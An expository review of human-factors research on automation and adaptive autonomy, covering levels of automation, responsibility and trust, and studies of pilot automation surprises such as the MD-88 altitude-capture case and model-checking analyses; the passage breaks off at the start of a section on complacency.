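# Fixed-Capability Automation and Adaptive Autonomy: Trust, Control and Responsibility

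## How does adaptive autonomy differ from automation with fixed capabilities?

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person used to do or could have done. Examples include washing machines, lifts and aircraft autopilots. Most of these machines have fixed capabilities, meaning that engineers decide in advance which functions the machine performs, and using it does not change them. Adaptive autonomy is a system's capacity to respond to new demands by choosing courses of action that its designers did not specify or by changing its own abilities. Software that plans a spacecraft's activities far from Earth has some of this capacity, as do AI agents, which are programs that work towards a goal over many steps with little human direction.

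Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined fixed automation since at least the 1950s, often in aviation. It is still unclear whether their findings apply to machines whose capabilities change. The answer affects how much control people should keep over such machines and who is responsible for the harm they cause.

### One task, done three ways

A pilot holding an aircraft at 10,000 feet by hand watches the altimeter, eases the nose up when the needle drops, and takes the correction off before the aircraft climbs too far. She also knows why she is at that altitude (air traffic control assigned it, and there are hills below), and that affects what she does if an engine starts to run rough.

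A simple altitude-hold autopilot does a narrower job. It compares the measured altitude with the target and computes a correction to the aircraft's pitch, roughly

pitch correction = K₁ × (target altitude − actual altitude) − K₂ × (rate of climb)

Engineers choose the constants K₁ and K₂ before the aircraft enters service. Doubling the error doubles the first term, and the second term damps the climb so that the aircraft does not overshoot. Real autopilots have more terms and limits, but they work on the same basic principle. If ice builds up on the wings, drag rises, the aircraft sinks a little, and the autopilot raises the nose. The steeper angle slows the aircraft, so it sinks again and the autopilot raises the nose further. If nobody adds power, the autopilot can hold the aircraft at 10,000 feet almost until the wings stall, making each correction exactly as designed.

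A system that replans would keep to the altitude only while that served its goals. Its designers give it those goals (reach the destination, stay clear of terrain and ice), a model of how the aircraft flies, and a procedure for searching through combinations of actions. When the ice appears, the search might produce a manoeuvre that no engineer specified, such as a descent to 7,000 feet with a turn to the west, over lower ground. This may be a good manoeuvre, but it could also cross another aircraft's path if nobody included other traffic in the model.

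### Supervising a machine, and deciding what to give it

Once the autopilot is flying, the pilot picks the altitude, watches the instruments and takes the controls back if something looks wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. A machine with sensors, motors and a computer runs itself for short periods in restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or operates it directly.

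The idea owes a lot to research on undersea work. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people could operate remote vehicles and mechanical arms in water where divers faced serious danger. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan described one such system, SUPERMAN, in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a job and the computer handled the well-defined ones. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and pressed buttons to build a short program in which the arm grasped the nut, turned it half a revolution, pulled outwards and measured the force. If the resistance was above a threshold the operator had set, the nut was still on the thread and the arm repeated the sequence. Otherwise the program ended and the operator regained control.

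The nut program reacts to what happens, but it isn't autonomous, because a person wrote both branches. A machine with fixed capabilities can react in many ways, as long as somebody programmed each reaction.

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, gave an early answer to the question of which jobs machines should do. Its "Fitts list" has eleven entries. Humans appeared better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing and recalling large amounts of information over long periods, inductive reasoning and judgement. Machines appeared better at fast and forceful responses, routine repetition, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deductive reasoning (including computation) and doing many things at once. Some of these entries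 no longer hold, most obviously the one on long-term storage, and the report itself warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build.

Critics have objected that the list ignores tasks that both or neither can do well, and that it allocates each task permanently. Dekker and Woods rejected the approach because it assumes that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a theory of which tasks people automate, arguing that people mostly automate what machines do better. That seems right, but the list is a poor guide to machines that change their own abilities, because the strengths and weaknesses it gives for the machine would keep changing.

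Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels, from full human control to none. As the scale is usually summarised, the person does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 up, the computer acts without first consulting the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and reports only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it decides and acts without involving the person at all.

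*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) also splits a task into stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different level. An altitude alerter measures the aircraft's altitude, detects when it has strayed from the set value and sounds a tone, leaving the rest to the pilot. The altitude-hold autopilot also moves the control surfaces, though the pilot still chooses the altitude. The replanning system could choose the altitude as well. The degree of automation is how much of this process, from sensing to acting, the machine performs.

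The levels of the ladder do not separate fixed machines from adaptive ones. A thermostat is near the top because it switches the heating on without human approval, yet its capabilities are fixed. A replanning system that proposes a new route and waits for the pilot's approval is in the middle, at level 5, but may propose a route that nobody has thought of. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar complaint from Kaber, who argued in 2018 that the older taxonomies did not refer to agents that can form objectives and work out their own courses of action.

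### What counts as autonomy

The US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Department of Defense, has defined autonomy in two different ways. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeats the definition from the board's 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, which defines autonomy as a capability that lets a particular action be automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". In its summer study on autonomy, the Defense Science Board (2016) held that a system under prescriptive rules that permit no deviation is automated, not autonomous. An autonomous system must be able to "compose and select among different courses of action" to reach its goals, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. An altitude-hold autopilot meets the 2012 definition but not the 2016 one.

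The later test separates the autopilot from the replanner, as a definition should, but the word "compose" is imprecise. A system that picks one of twenty stored recovery manoeuvres is only selecting, while one that joins stored pieces in a new order is composing, though from parts that engineers supplied. The difference between them is a matter of degree. A tester would also struggle to measure a machine's "understanding".

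Xu and colleagues instead distinguish deterministic machines, which follow fixed rules, from AI systems, whose behaviour can evolve and produce unexpected results. Their example of a deterministic machine is an airliner's autopilot, since the pilots must take over at once when something happens that it was not designed to handle. The researchers say AI systems can adapt to unpredictable environments to some extent, but acknowledge that parts of this account depended on technology that might not yet exist. The human-factors researcher Peter Hancock emphasises the shrinking contact between newer systems and any human controller in *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), where he also calls for constraints on these systems.

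Determinism does not reliably distinguish adaptive autonomy from fixed-capability automation. A planning program can produce a plan its designers never imagined, even if it returns the same plan every time it gets the same inputs. A fixed machine can behave erratically because of a faulty sensor, without having learned anything.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) traces the trouble to the word "autonomy", which covers two properties. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A replanning autopilot might be able to plan a safe descent but lack permission to fly it. NASA's early Mars rovers were in roughly that position. A large team on Earth directed them closely because engineers did not fully trust the rovers' abilities and a mistake would have been very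 costly. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. Over-trust is giving a machine more freedom than its competence warrants. Even a machine that is highly self-sufficient and self-directed can cause problems if the people around it cannot tell what it is doing or why.

The distinction also clears up an oddity in the Defense Science Board's 2016 text, which says autonomy results from delegating a decision but then tests for it by a system's ability to compose a course of action. Delegation concerns self-directedness, while that ability is closer to self-sufficiency.

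### Why one scale is not enough

The first of the seven myths that Bradshaw and colleagues dispute is that autonomy is a single quantity. The second is that a ladder of levels can guide the development of new systems. The other five are that autonomy is a "widget", a component to build and install; that "autonomous systems" are autonomous without qualification; that full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together; that a machine simply replaces or multiplies human ability; and that full autonomy is both possible and always desirable.

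They base much of their case on the point that self-sufficiency depends on the situation. A home thermostat works well at home but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A Navy SEAL looks highly autonomous but depends heavily on his team. Automation also changes people's work rather than simply replacing it. A household robot may do many things on its own, but its owner now has to set its goals and monitor it, which is different work that requires different skills. The same change of role leads to automation surprises, in which the machine does something its operator did not expect.

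They argue that levels of autonomy can't be put in a single order, since one machine can be low in self-sufficiency and high in self-directedness at once. They also quote the 2012 Defense Science Board report, in which the board recommended that the Department of Defense give up the debate over levels. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each can divide the work between person and computer differently. The board partly blamed readers who took Sheridan's levels to mean that a vehicle operates at one level at a time.

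Hancock (2020), in *Driving Into the Future*, makes a similar case against the scale for cars from SAE, the engineering society, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The steps between levels are not equal, as the numbering suggests they are. Cars at level 0, supposedly without automation, already had cruise control. He thinks it is worse that the scale has turned from a description into a design plan, which assumes that level 5 must be better than level 3 and that the driver must lose whatever control the machine gains.

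Both articles rely more on concepts and cases than on experiments, and their arguments are mainly against giving a whole vehicle a single number. The arguments apply less to the narrower question of whether a person approves a particular decision beforehand or hears about it afterwards. Sheridan and Verplank's levels still describe that well enough.

### Three things called "adaptive"

Writers use "adaptive" for at least three arrangements, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

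One kind of adaptation is the reallocation of tasks between person and machine during operation. On an ordinary flight, pilots commonly control steering and height by hand at take-off, pass height to the automation in the climb, hand over both in the cruise and take one back for the descent. This is adaptable automation, because the person makes the switch. In adaptive automation, the system makes it. De Winter and Dodou mention a ground collision avoidance system that engineers tested on fighter aircraft. Such a system takes the controls when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up and then returns the controls to the pilot. The manoeuvre can be entirely fixed in advance, but the handover needs care because the switch must come at the right moment and the pilot must know at each instant whether the system has control.

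The replanning autopilot adapts in another way, by choosing new actions while its software stays the same. NASA's Remote Agent, an architecture for directing spacecraft on distant missions, is a real example. Signals from Earth take so long to arrive that a spacecraft waiting for instructions could miss an unexpected chance for science or respond too late to an urgent fault. It can be clear who controls such a spacecraft, but engineers cannot test every plan the software might produce. They have to judge the model and the search procedure instead, and hope that these work in situations nobody tried.

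A system learns in service when its behaviour changes because of data gathered after people have put it into use. Amazon's recommendation engine, one of the Defense Science Board's examples from 2016, uses large amounts of customer data, so a purchase today can alter what the shop suggests tomorrow. The stakes are low when the suggestions are for books, but they would be higher for an autopilot that readjusted K₁ and K₂ after every flight. If two identical aircraft left the factory and one spent the winter flying over mountains and the other over the sea, by spring they would respond differently to the same gust. The engineers' tests before delivery would have used constants that neither aircraft still had.

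Machine learning alone does not make a system adaptive. If engineers train a program and then freeze it before release, its abilities stay fixed, even if some of its outputs are surprising. The Defense Science Board's 2016 forecast listed learning from training data as already available and separately listed learning "by doing, watching" as likely in the near term.

Adaptive autonomy includes choosing new actions and learning during operation. Adaptive automation is a separate concept that concerns how tasks are divided between people and machines, and a machine with entirely fixed capabilities can take part in it.

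### Authority, responsibility and trust

Authority is the power to make or override a decision. Responsibility is being answerable for it, and one party can have the authority while another has the responsibility. A Defense Science Board briefing on unmanned systems lists "gaps between responsibility and authority" among their consequences. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people bear responsibility for consequences and that only people decide what authority a machine gets. On that view, an autopilot with complete authority over altitude has no responsibility for the consequences.

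"Responsible" has several meanings. Suppose a mechanic leaves tape over the small opening through which the altimeter senses outside air pressure. The altimeter gives a false reading, and the autopilot follows it into the path of another aircraft. Anything that helped cause this is causally responsible, including the tape and the autopilot. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The mechanic's duties included removing the tape, and the captain's include keeping the flight safe, even if the mechanic made a mistake. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise, and on most accounts it requires some control over what happened and some chance of knowing the risk. If nothing in the cockpit could have revealed the fault, the captain failed to fulfil her duty but may deserve no blame. Legal responsibility is whatever the law makes a person or company answer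 for, through punishment or compensation. The airline may have to pay even if none of its managers did anything wrong.

Supervisory control complicates these distinctions because the person stops performing the task but keeps the duties. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns that an active controller becomes a passive monitor whom society still holds responsible for the outcome. *Automation*, a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, addresses this by giving users meaningful work at every level of automation, since they need active involvement to exercise their responsibilities. Hancock notes that the traditional view puts the driver in control and therefore at fault, whereas a view of the whole system can expose the carmaker and its suppliers to liability.

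Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do what they need when they stand to lose something if it does not. Reliance is leaving the task to the system. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), treat trust as only one influence on whether people switch automation on or off, alongside workload and risk. A busy pilot may rely on an autopilot she does not much trust, or on a quiet day fly by hand for practice even though she trusts the autopilot completely. Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". False alarms commonly lead to disuse.

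## How do automation surprises come about?

In an automation surprise, the machine is usually working as its engineers designed it, but the crew expected something else. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected a typical case from pilots of the Boeing 737-300. The flight management system, a computer that stores the route and can steer the aircraft along it, had calculated where to begin the descent, but the aircraft reached that point and stayed level. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 and nobody had entered the new altitude. By the time the pilots worked this out, their airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an air traffic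 control alert and pushed the airspeed up to its limit.

Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings described the mechanism behind such events in 1997, and Woods and Sarter described it again in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998). A mismatch develops between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it is going to do. The cause can be a wrong entry, a forgotten entry or a mode change that nobody commanded. The mismatch has no visible effect for a while, because an aircraft that will miss its descent looks just like one that will begin it on time.

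Pilots usually discover the gap when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays that show the automation's settings. They may then have little time to correct the problem. In February 2007 the first officer of a DC-9 cruising at about 34,000 feet cleaned the autopilot's control panel with a wet wipe and knocked it out of altitude hold into a climb. Light turbulence kept the pilots from noticing straight away, according to the captain's report, which the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) published. An altitude alerter sounded at 34,250 feet, and the first officer took the aircraft back down. Because the alerter responded to the aircraft's height, it could sound only after the aircraft had strayed.

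### An altitude capture lost in a tenth of a second

The best-documented example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA reported the example, and Rushby (2002) analysed it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The autopilot in this case controls a climb through its pitch mode. In vertical-speed mode, the aircraft climbs at the rate the pilot sets. In airspeed mode, it climbs at the rate that keeps its speed constant, and in altitude-hold mode it stays level. A separate function, altitude capture, determines where the climb ends. Setting a target altitude arms capture, and the aircraft stops climbing at that altitude. If capture is not armed, a climb in vertical-speed or airspeed mode continues indefinitely.

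To level off smoothly, the autopilot enters a fourth pitch mode, also called altitude capture, as the aircraft nears its target altitude. At that moment it disarms the capture function, because the new pitch mode now does the same job.

The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000.

| What happened | Pitch mode afterwards | Capture armed? | Would the aircraft stop at 5,000 ft? | What the captain probably expected |
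|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 ft and a climb of about 2,000 ft a minute | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | A stop at 5,000 ft |
| Passing 4,000 ft, captain presses the airspeed button | Airspeed | Yes | Yes | A stop at 5,000 ft |
| Three seconds later, autopilot begins to level off | Altitude capture | No | Yes | A stop at 5,000 ft |
| A tenth of a second later, captain adjusts the climb rate to about 4,000 ft a minute | Vertical speed | No | No | A stop at 5,000 ft |
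| Aircraft passes 5,000 ft and captain presses altitude hold | Altitude hold | No | No | He has noticed the problem |

In the third row the aircraft would still have stopped climbing, but only because of its pitch mode. When the captain adjusted the climb rate, vertical-speed mode replaced that pitch mode and nothing was left to end the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said. He had noticed the problem but misread its cause, because the capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly. At 4,000 feet a minute, an aircraft climbs 500 feet in seven and a half seconds, and the extra height could have taken this one into airspace that controllers had assigned to another aircraft.

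The captain's adjustment was a mode error, an action that suits one mode when the machine is in another. A moment earlier, the same turn of the wheel would have set a faster climb to 5,000 feet, but now it set a faster climb with no stopping point. The error came from an indirect mode change, in which the autopilot had switched modes in response to the aircraft's height rather than to anything the captain had just pressed.

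Watching the display would not have helped the pilot, because nobody can read a display and stop a hand that is already moving in a tenth of a second. The only warning that the autopilot was in this vulnerable combination of modes was the disappearance of the letters ALT from a small window. For this sort of reason, Woods and Sarter treat mode errors as a joint failure, in which a person loses track of the mode and the machine is built so that one input has different effects in different modes.

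### When the machine acts first

Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the machine acts without having just been instructed to, the operator has gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The MD-88 case had all three.

Early research on mode errors dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until somebody pressed a key. An autopilot can also change modes by itself, either when the aircraft reaches a target or to protect the aircraft from an unsafe command. If a 737-300 pilot in vertical-speed mode asks for too steep a climb, the airspeed drops out of its permitted range and the autopilot reverts to level-change mode. The rate of climb can then change sharply even though nobody has touched the controls.

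Sarter and Woods received 28 reports of mode changes like this when they asked 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times the automation had surprised them. They sent the questionnaire to 887 pilots, and 135 replied. Pilots with a memorable surprise to describe may have been more likely to reply, so the reports are better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur.

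Pilots called these changes "uncommanded", but many resulted from instructions they had entered earlier. When one crew missed its descent, the aircraft was following what the crew had entered before take-off. A flight management system can hold an instruction for hours, and the longer the delay between an instruction and its effect, the harder it is to connect the two.

Sarter and Woods later studied the Airbus A320, whose automation had more autonomy. They surveyed its pilots in 1997, then ran an experiment in which crews flew whole missions in a simulator. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports that mode errors and surprises still occurred on this more advanced aircraft. There also seemed to be more chances for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Pilots of older aircraft typically erred by pressing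 the wrong thing, but A320 pilots could err simply by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods suggest that the system's greater autonomy and the tighter links between its parts may be the reason, though a comparison between aircraft that differ in many ways can't settle this.

### What pilots do not know about their autopilots

A mental model is a person's idea of how a machine behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. Pilots need to know what cancels an altitude capture, for example, but not how engineers wrote the software.

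Sarter and Woods ran a simulator experiment, published in 1994, to find the gaps in pilots' models. Fourteen of the 20 participants were experienced on the 737-300, with an average of about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator while an instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers planted tasks, failures and questions along the way, based on problems pilots had described in the survey.

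Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse when the situation was unusual. Just before take-off, the instructor asked how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottles automatically push the engine throttles towards take-off thrust. A pilot who pulls the throttles back at 40 knots must therefore also disconnect the autothrottles, or the throttles will advance again. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and one of the four who included it did not know why it mattered.

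Pilots had similar trouble with the approach mode. Once this mode has locked on to the two radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway, pilots can disengage it in three ways. Three pilots knew them all, seven knew none, and another seven named at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. If a controller had ordered an immediate turn to avoid a collision, this last group could have lost time trying a method that would not work. Only one pilot in 20 could predict every mode indication that would appear during the take-off run.

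These pilots were describing what they would do, and some might have done better if they had been operating the controls. In the debriefing, two who had been unsure about the autothrottles argued that they could hold the throttles back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not know that the throttles will advance has no reason to hold them.

Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees entered new targets at least once and then forgot to engage the mode that would use them, compared with only two of the 14 experienced pilots. But all the trainees and half of the experienced pilots had difficulty using the flight management system to follow a course outbound from a radio beacon. The system always flies towards a point, so the pilot first has to create one further along the course.

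Such gaps can last for years because pilots get by with a few familiar modes and rarely meet situations that would expose their mistakes. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Training does not always fill the gaps either. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service.

More than two decades later, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested a larger group in a different way in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which a properly working autopilot did something unexpected. They asked the pilots for as many explanations as they could think of, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. Every pilot explained the take-off event, and 89 pilots received each of the other four events.

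| Event | Why it happened | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable | Pilots with no acceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft overshoots the radio beam that leads to the runway | It met the beam at too sharp an angle for the autopilot's permitted turn | 83% | 9% |
| Aircraft ignores a new heading just after take-off | The autopilot does not accept a turn below a certain height | 48% | 32% |
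| Aircraft fails to level off at a newly assigned altitude | The autopilot was already capturing the previous altitude | 49% | 42% |
| Aircraft does not join the approach to a new runway | The change of runway left a break in the stored route | 29% | 58% |
| Aircraft misses the altitudes required during its descent | Its position, height and speed made them unreachable | 21% | 61% |

In their abstract, Mauro and colleagues report that 19% to 86% of answers were complete and correct. Those figures match the numbers of pilots in their results (19 of 89 for the descent and 86 of 178 for the take-off), but the percentages there run from 21% to 83%. The marking was fairly generous, since an answer that named the right cause counted even if it did not explain how that cause produced the effect.

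Neither flying hours, experience with automation nor the source of training predicted how well a pilot did. Mauro and colleagues think complexity explains the differences between events. Anyone who has flown an aircraft by hand knows that a late, sharp turn will overshoot, so the autopilot's overshoot makes sense. Hand-flying doesn't teach pilots how a computer stores a route. This explanation is plausible, but five events is a small sample, and the easy one may have been the most familiar. The instructions also warned pilots that some events might not apply to their current aircraft, so some wrong answers may concern equipment they had never used. Even so, only about half the pilots explained the altitude event, which resembles the MD-88 case, acceptably throughout, even though they had no aircraft to fly at the time.

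### Displays that pilots look at without seeing

The information a pilot needs is often available in the cockpit. Woods and Sarter distinguish this availability from observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to extract the meaning from the data. Airliners show the active modes as short labels on the main flight display, and these labels have poor observability. One pilot told the researchers that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it".

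In the 737 experiment, Sarter and Woods simulated the loss of the glideslope, the radio beam that sets the angle of descent to the runway, at about 3,000 feet. The indicator and guidance bars vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at the display and the observers did not time the delay precisely. The MD-88 crew had a similar problem because the sign of danger was again something disappearing, and people are much better at noticing a light come on than a word disappear.

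Feedback can also be weak because the automation compensates for problems so well. When an altitude-hold autopilot corrects for the effects of icing, the pilot may get no hint of trouble until she suddenly has to take over. A human co-pilot making the same corrections would probably have mentioned that the controls felt heavy, or the pilot would have seen the effort and asked about it.

Woods and Sarter cautioned against trying to prevent surprises by adding a separate warning for each problem. A tone that sounds whenever the automation makes a correction soon becomes a nuisance, and an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to come too early or too late. They wanted displays that draw attention to mode changes and show what the automation will do next. Their model was the moving map, which shows a pilot at a glance where the aircraft is going. No display as good existed for climbs and descents,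 and one would be harder to build because the pilot has to follow how height changes along the route over time.

### Why surprises come at the busiest times

A pilot who is puzzled by the autopilot during a quiet cruise has time to look into it, but loses that time when something goes wrong. Under what Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle, the crew must find, understand and pass on more information as things get worse or happen faster. Any extra work needed to operate the automation, such as paging through screens to find a setting, then comes when the crew has the least time for it. The human-factors researcher Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for technology that helps most when there is little to do and gets in the way when there is a lot.

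A change of runway late in the flight can lead to an automation surprise. The crew has to speak to the controller, find the new chart and slow the aircraft down while one pilot looks down at a keyboard to alter the stored route. If the new route has a break in it, the aircraft flies straight on.

Experienced pilots seem to have learned to avoid this, partly by knowing when to use less automation. When pilots in the 737 experiment had to pick up a course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots chose the simpler method of entering a few settings on the autopilot's panel, while five of the six trainees chose to program the flight management system. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, where there was more time, most of the experienced pilots did program the system. The comparison is rough because there were only six trainees, but it fits what the experienced pilots said about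 having time to spare at that height.

### Finding a surprise by computer search

Simulator flights can uncover surprises before an aircraft enters service, but they cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences of button presses and mode changes. Rushby, a computer scientist, showed how a computer could search them all. His method describes both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines, which are sets of possible states with rules for moving between them. A program then runs the two side by side through every possible sequence of events, an exhaustive search known as model checking, and stops if it finds a mismatch.

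Three variables were enough for the MD-88 case. The first is the autopilot's pitch mode, which has four possible values. The second is whether capture is armed, and the third is whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude, so there are at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The pilot can select vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, or press a button that turns capture on and off. The aircraft can also come near the chosen altitude, or reach it. In the pilot's simpler model, only pressing the capture button and reaching the altitude affect whether capture is on.

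The autopilot and the pilot's model agree as long as

pilot expects a capture = (capture is armed) or (pitch mode is altitude capture)

The program starts with capture off, so both sides are false. The pilot presses the capture button and both become true. As the aircraft nears its altitude, the autopilot disarms capture but enters the altitude-capture pitch mode, so the right-hand side stays true. Then the pilot selects vertical speed, which makes both halves of the right-hand side false, but the pilot still expects a capture. The program found this three-step path to the MD-88 surprise in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer.

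Palmer and the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson had already found the flaw by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They suggested leaving capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change in his model, the program found a new surprise, in which a pilot who pressed altitude hold during the climb would cancel the capture without expecting to. He corrected that, and the program found another. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time late in the climb, she would expect capture to be off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. The program stopped finding surprises only after he made the button do nothing during the final levelling-off.

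He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's expectation to the wrong value, and he added a light that comes on whenever capture is armed. As long as the pilot checks the light before every action, none of her own actions leads to a surprise. Real pilots are less dependable, judging by how long some took to notice the missing glideslope.

The method has other limits. Rushby did not claim that his rules matched those of the real MD-88, and he assumed a pilot who has no trouble paying attention or recalling the right mental model. He also used a generic mental model rather than any particular pilot's. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) defend this choice in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, arguing that a comparison with one individual's mental model would show little about whether the design itself tends to cause confusion.

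Campos and Harrison (2001) point out that the analyses by Rushby and by Leveson and Palmer were retrospective, drawing on flight simulations. Choosing the right three variables is easier when you already know what went wrong. The surprises in the repaired design are better evidence for the method, since Leveson and Palmer had not reported them. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined the search with simulation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, aiming to catch such problems early in design.

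### Surprise without adaptation

All the machines in these studies had fixed capabilities. Rushby's autopilot always follows the same rules to capture an altitude, and a pilot could in principle learn them all. A machine can surprise people without adapting if it has so many modes and transitions between them that its users lose track.

Much simpler machines have the same problem. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) examines a system that holds a car at a set speed or, behind slower traffic, at a set gap. Despite its name, the standard version follows fixed rules. It has two waiting states. If the driver has just switched it on, the "set" button starts it, and if the driver has cancelled it, the "resume" button restarts it at the old speed. Drivers often confuse the two states, and one common type of display labels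 both "standby". The paper proposes that two states should share a label only if every button has equivalent effects in both. In simulator tests with drivers, simplifying the system to match the display worked better than adding labels to the display.

Adaptation would most directly worsen the second condition, the gaps in the operator's mental model. A pilot who studies a fixed autopilot can come to understand it more accurately over time. If an autopilot's rules change, what the pilot learned earlier may no longer be correct.

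The airline in the 737 survey was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software at once, and the correct way to enter certain altitude restrictions depended on the version. Sarter and Woods received 54 reports of data-entry problems, most often an entry that the computer rejected because it was in the wrong format. Many of these problems occurred under time pressure, and some contributed to altitude violations. Although none of the software learned, the differences between versions were enough to make a habit that worked on one aircraft fail on the next. A system that learned in service could create such differences by itself, without a version number by which the pilot could recognize them.

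Learning might also prevent some surprises. Eom and Lee mention cruise control that uses machine learning to match the gap to the driver's style. The car may then brake at about the point where its owner would, which is less surprising than a factory setting. But someone who borrows the car would get a gap learned from the owner's driving, and might be surprised by it.

The other two conditions depend more on the design. A system that makes its own plans will do more things that nobody has just asked for, unless it has to wait for approval. Learning gives the display more to convey, though it does not in itself make the display worse. A label such as "altitude capture" is useful only while the mode still works as it did when the pilot trained on it. Woods and Sarter warned in 1998 that giving machines more autonomy without making their activities easier to observe would lead to surprises.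 The design would also be harder to check in advance, because a search like Rushby's covers only written rules, and engineers would have to repeat it whenever the machine changed them.

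## How often do automation surprises happen, and what harm do they do?

Simulator experiments show how automation surprises come about, but not how often pilots meet them at work. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to measure how common and how serious surprises were, which gave one of the few estimates from routine flying. When asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", 180 of the pilots described an event.

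Pilots had about three surprises a year on average. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. One pilot said that when a crew enters a new approach into the flight management system while already flying one, the aircraft may turn back towards the point where the approach begins. The pilot knew why it did this, "but a fraction of a second you are still surprised".

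Most surprises did little harm. In 90% of the events the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, such as the wrong height or speed, and only one pilot reported damage. If a pilot has three surprises a year and one in ten leads to an undesired state, the pilot will have a surprise worth reporting about once every three years. De Boer and Hurts give a range of once every one to three years.

Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight-control modes and in duty periods of more than eight hours. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe found that flying hours did not predict how well pilots explained a surprise. This need not conflict with the effect of experience, because a pilot can learn to avoid an awkward mode without learning how it works.

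Incident reports are a poorer guide to frequency. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) mentions a search of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incident reports, that found 4,361 reports containing some form of the word "surprise". Many of these may have nothing to do with automation, and the database does not count flights on which nothing happened. The review does conclude that surprises in aviation are quite frequent and usually make no difference to the flight, which fits the Dutch figures.

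The survey is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. It excludes crews who died because of a surprise, and its sample of 180 events is small. If one surprise in 100,000 ended in a crash, a sample of that size would almost certainly include no crashes, yet 10,000 pilots who each had three surprises a year would have a crash about every three years.

### Complacency or a mistaken expectation?

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations of why surprises happen.

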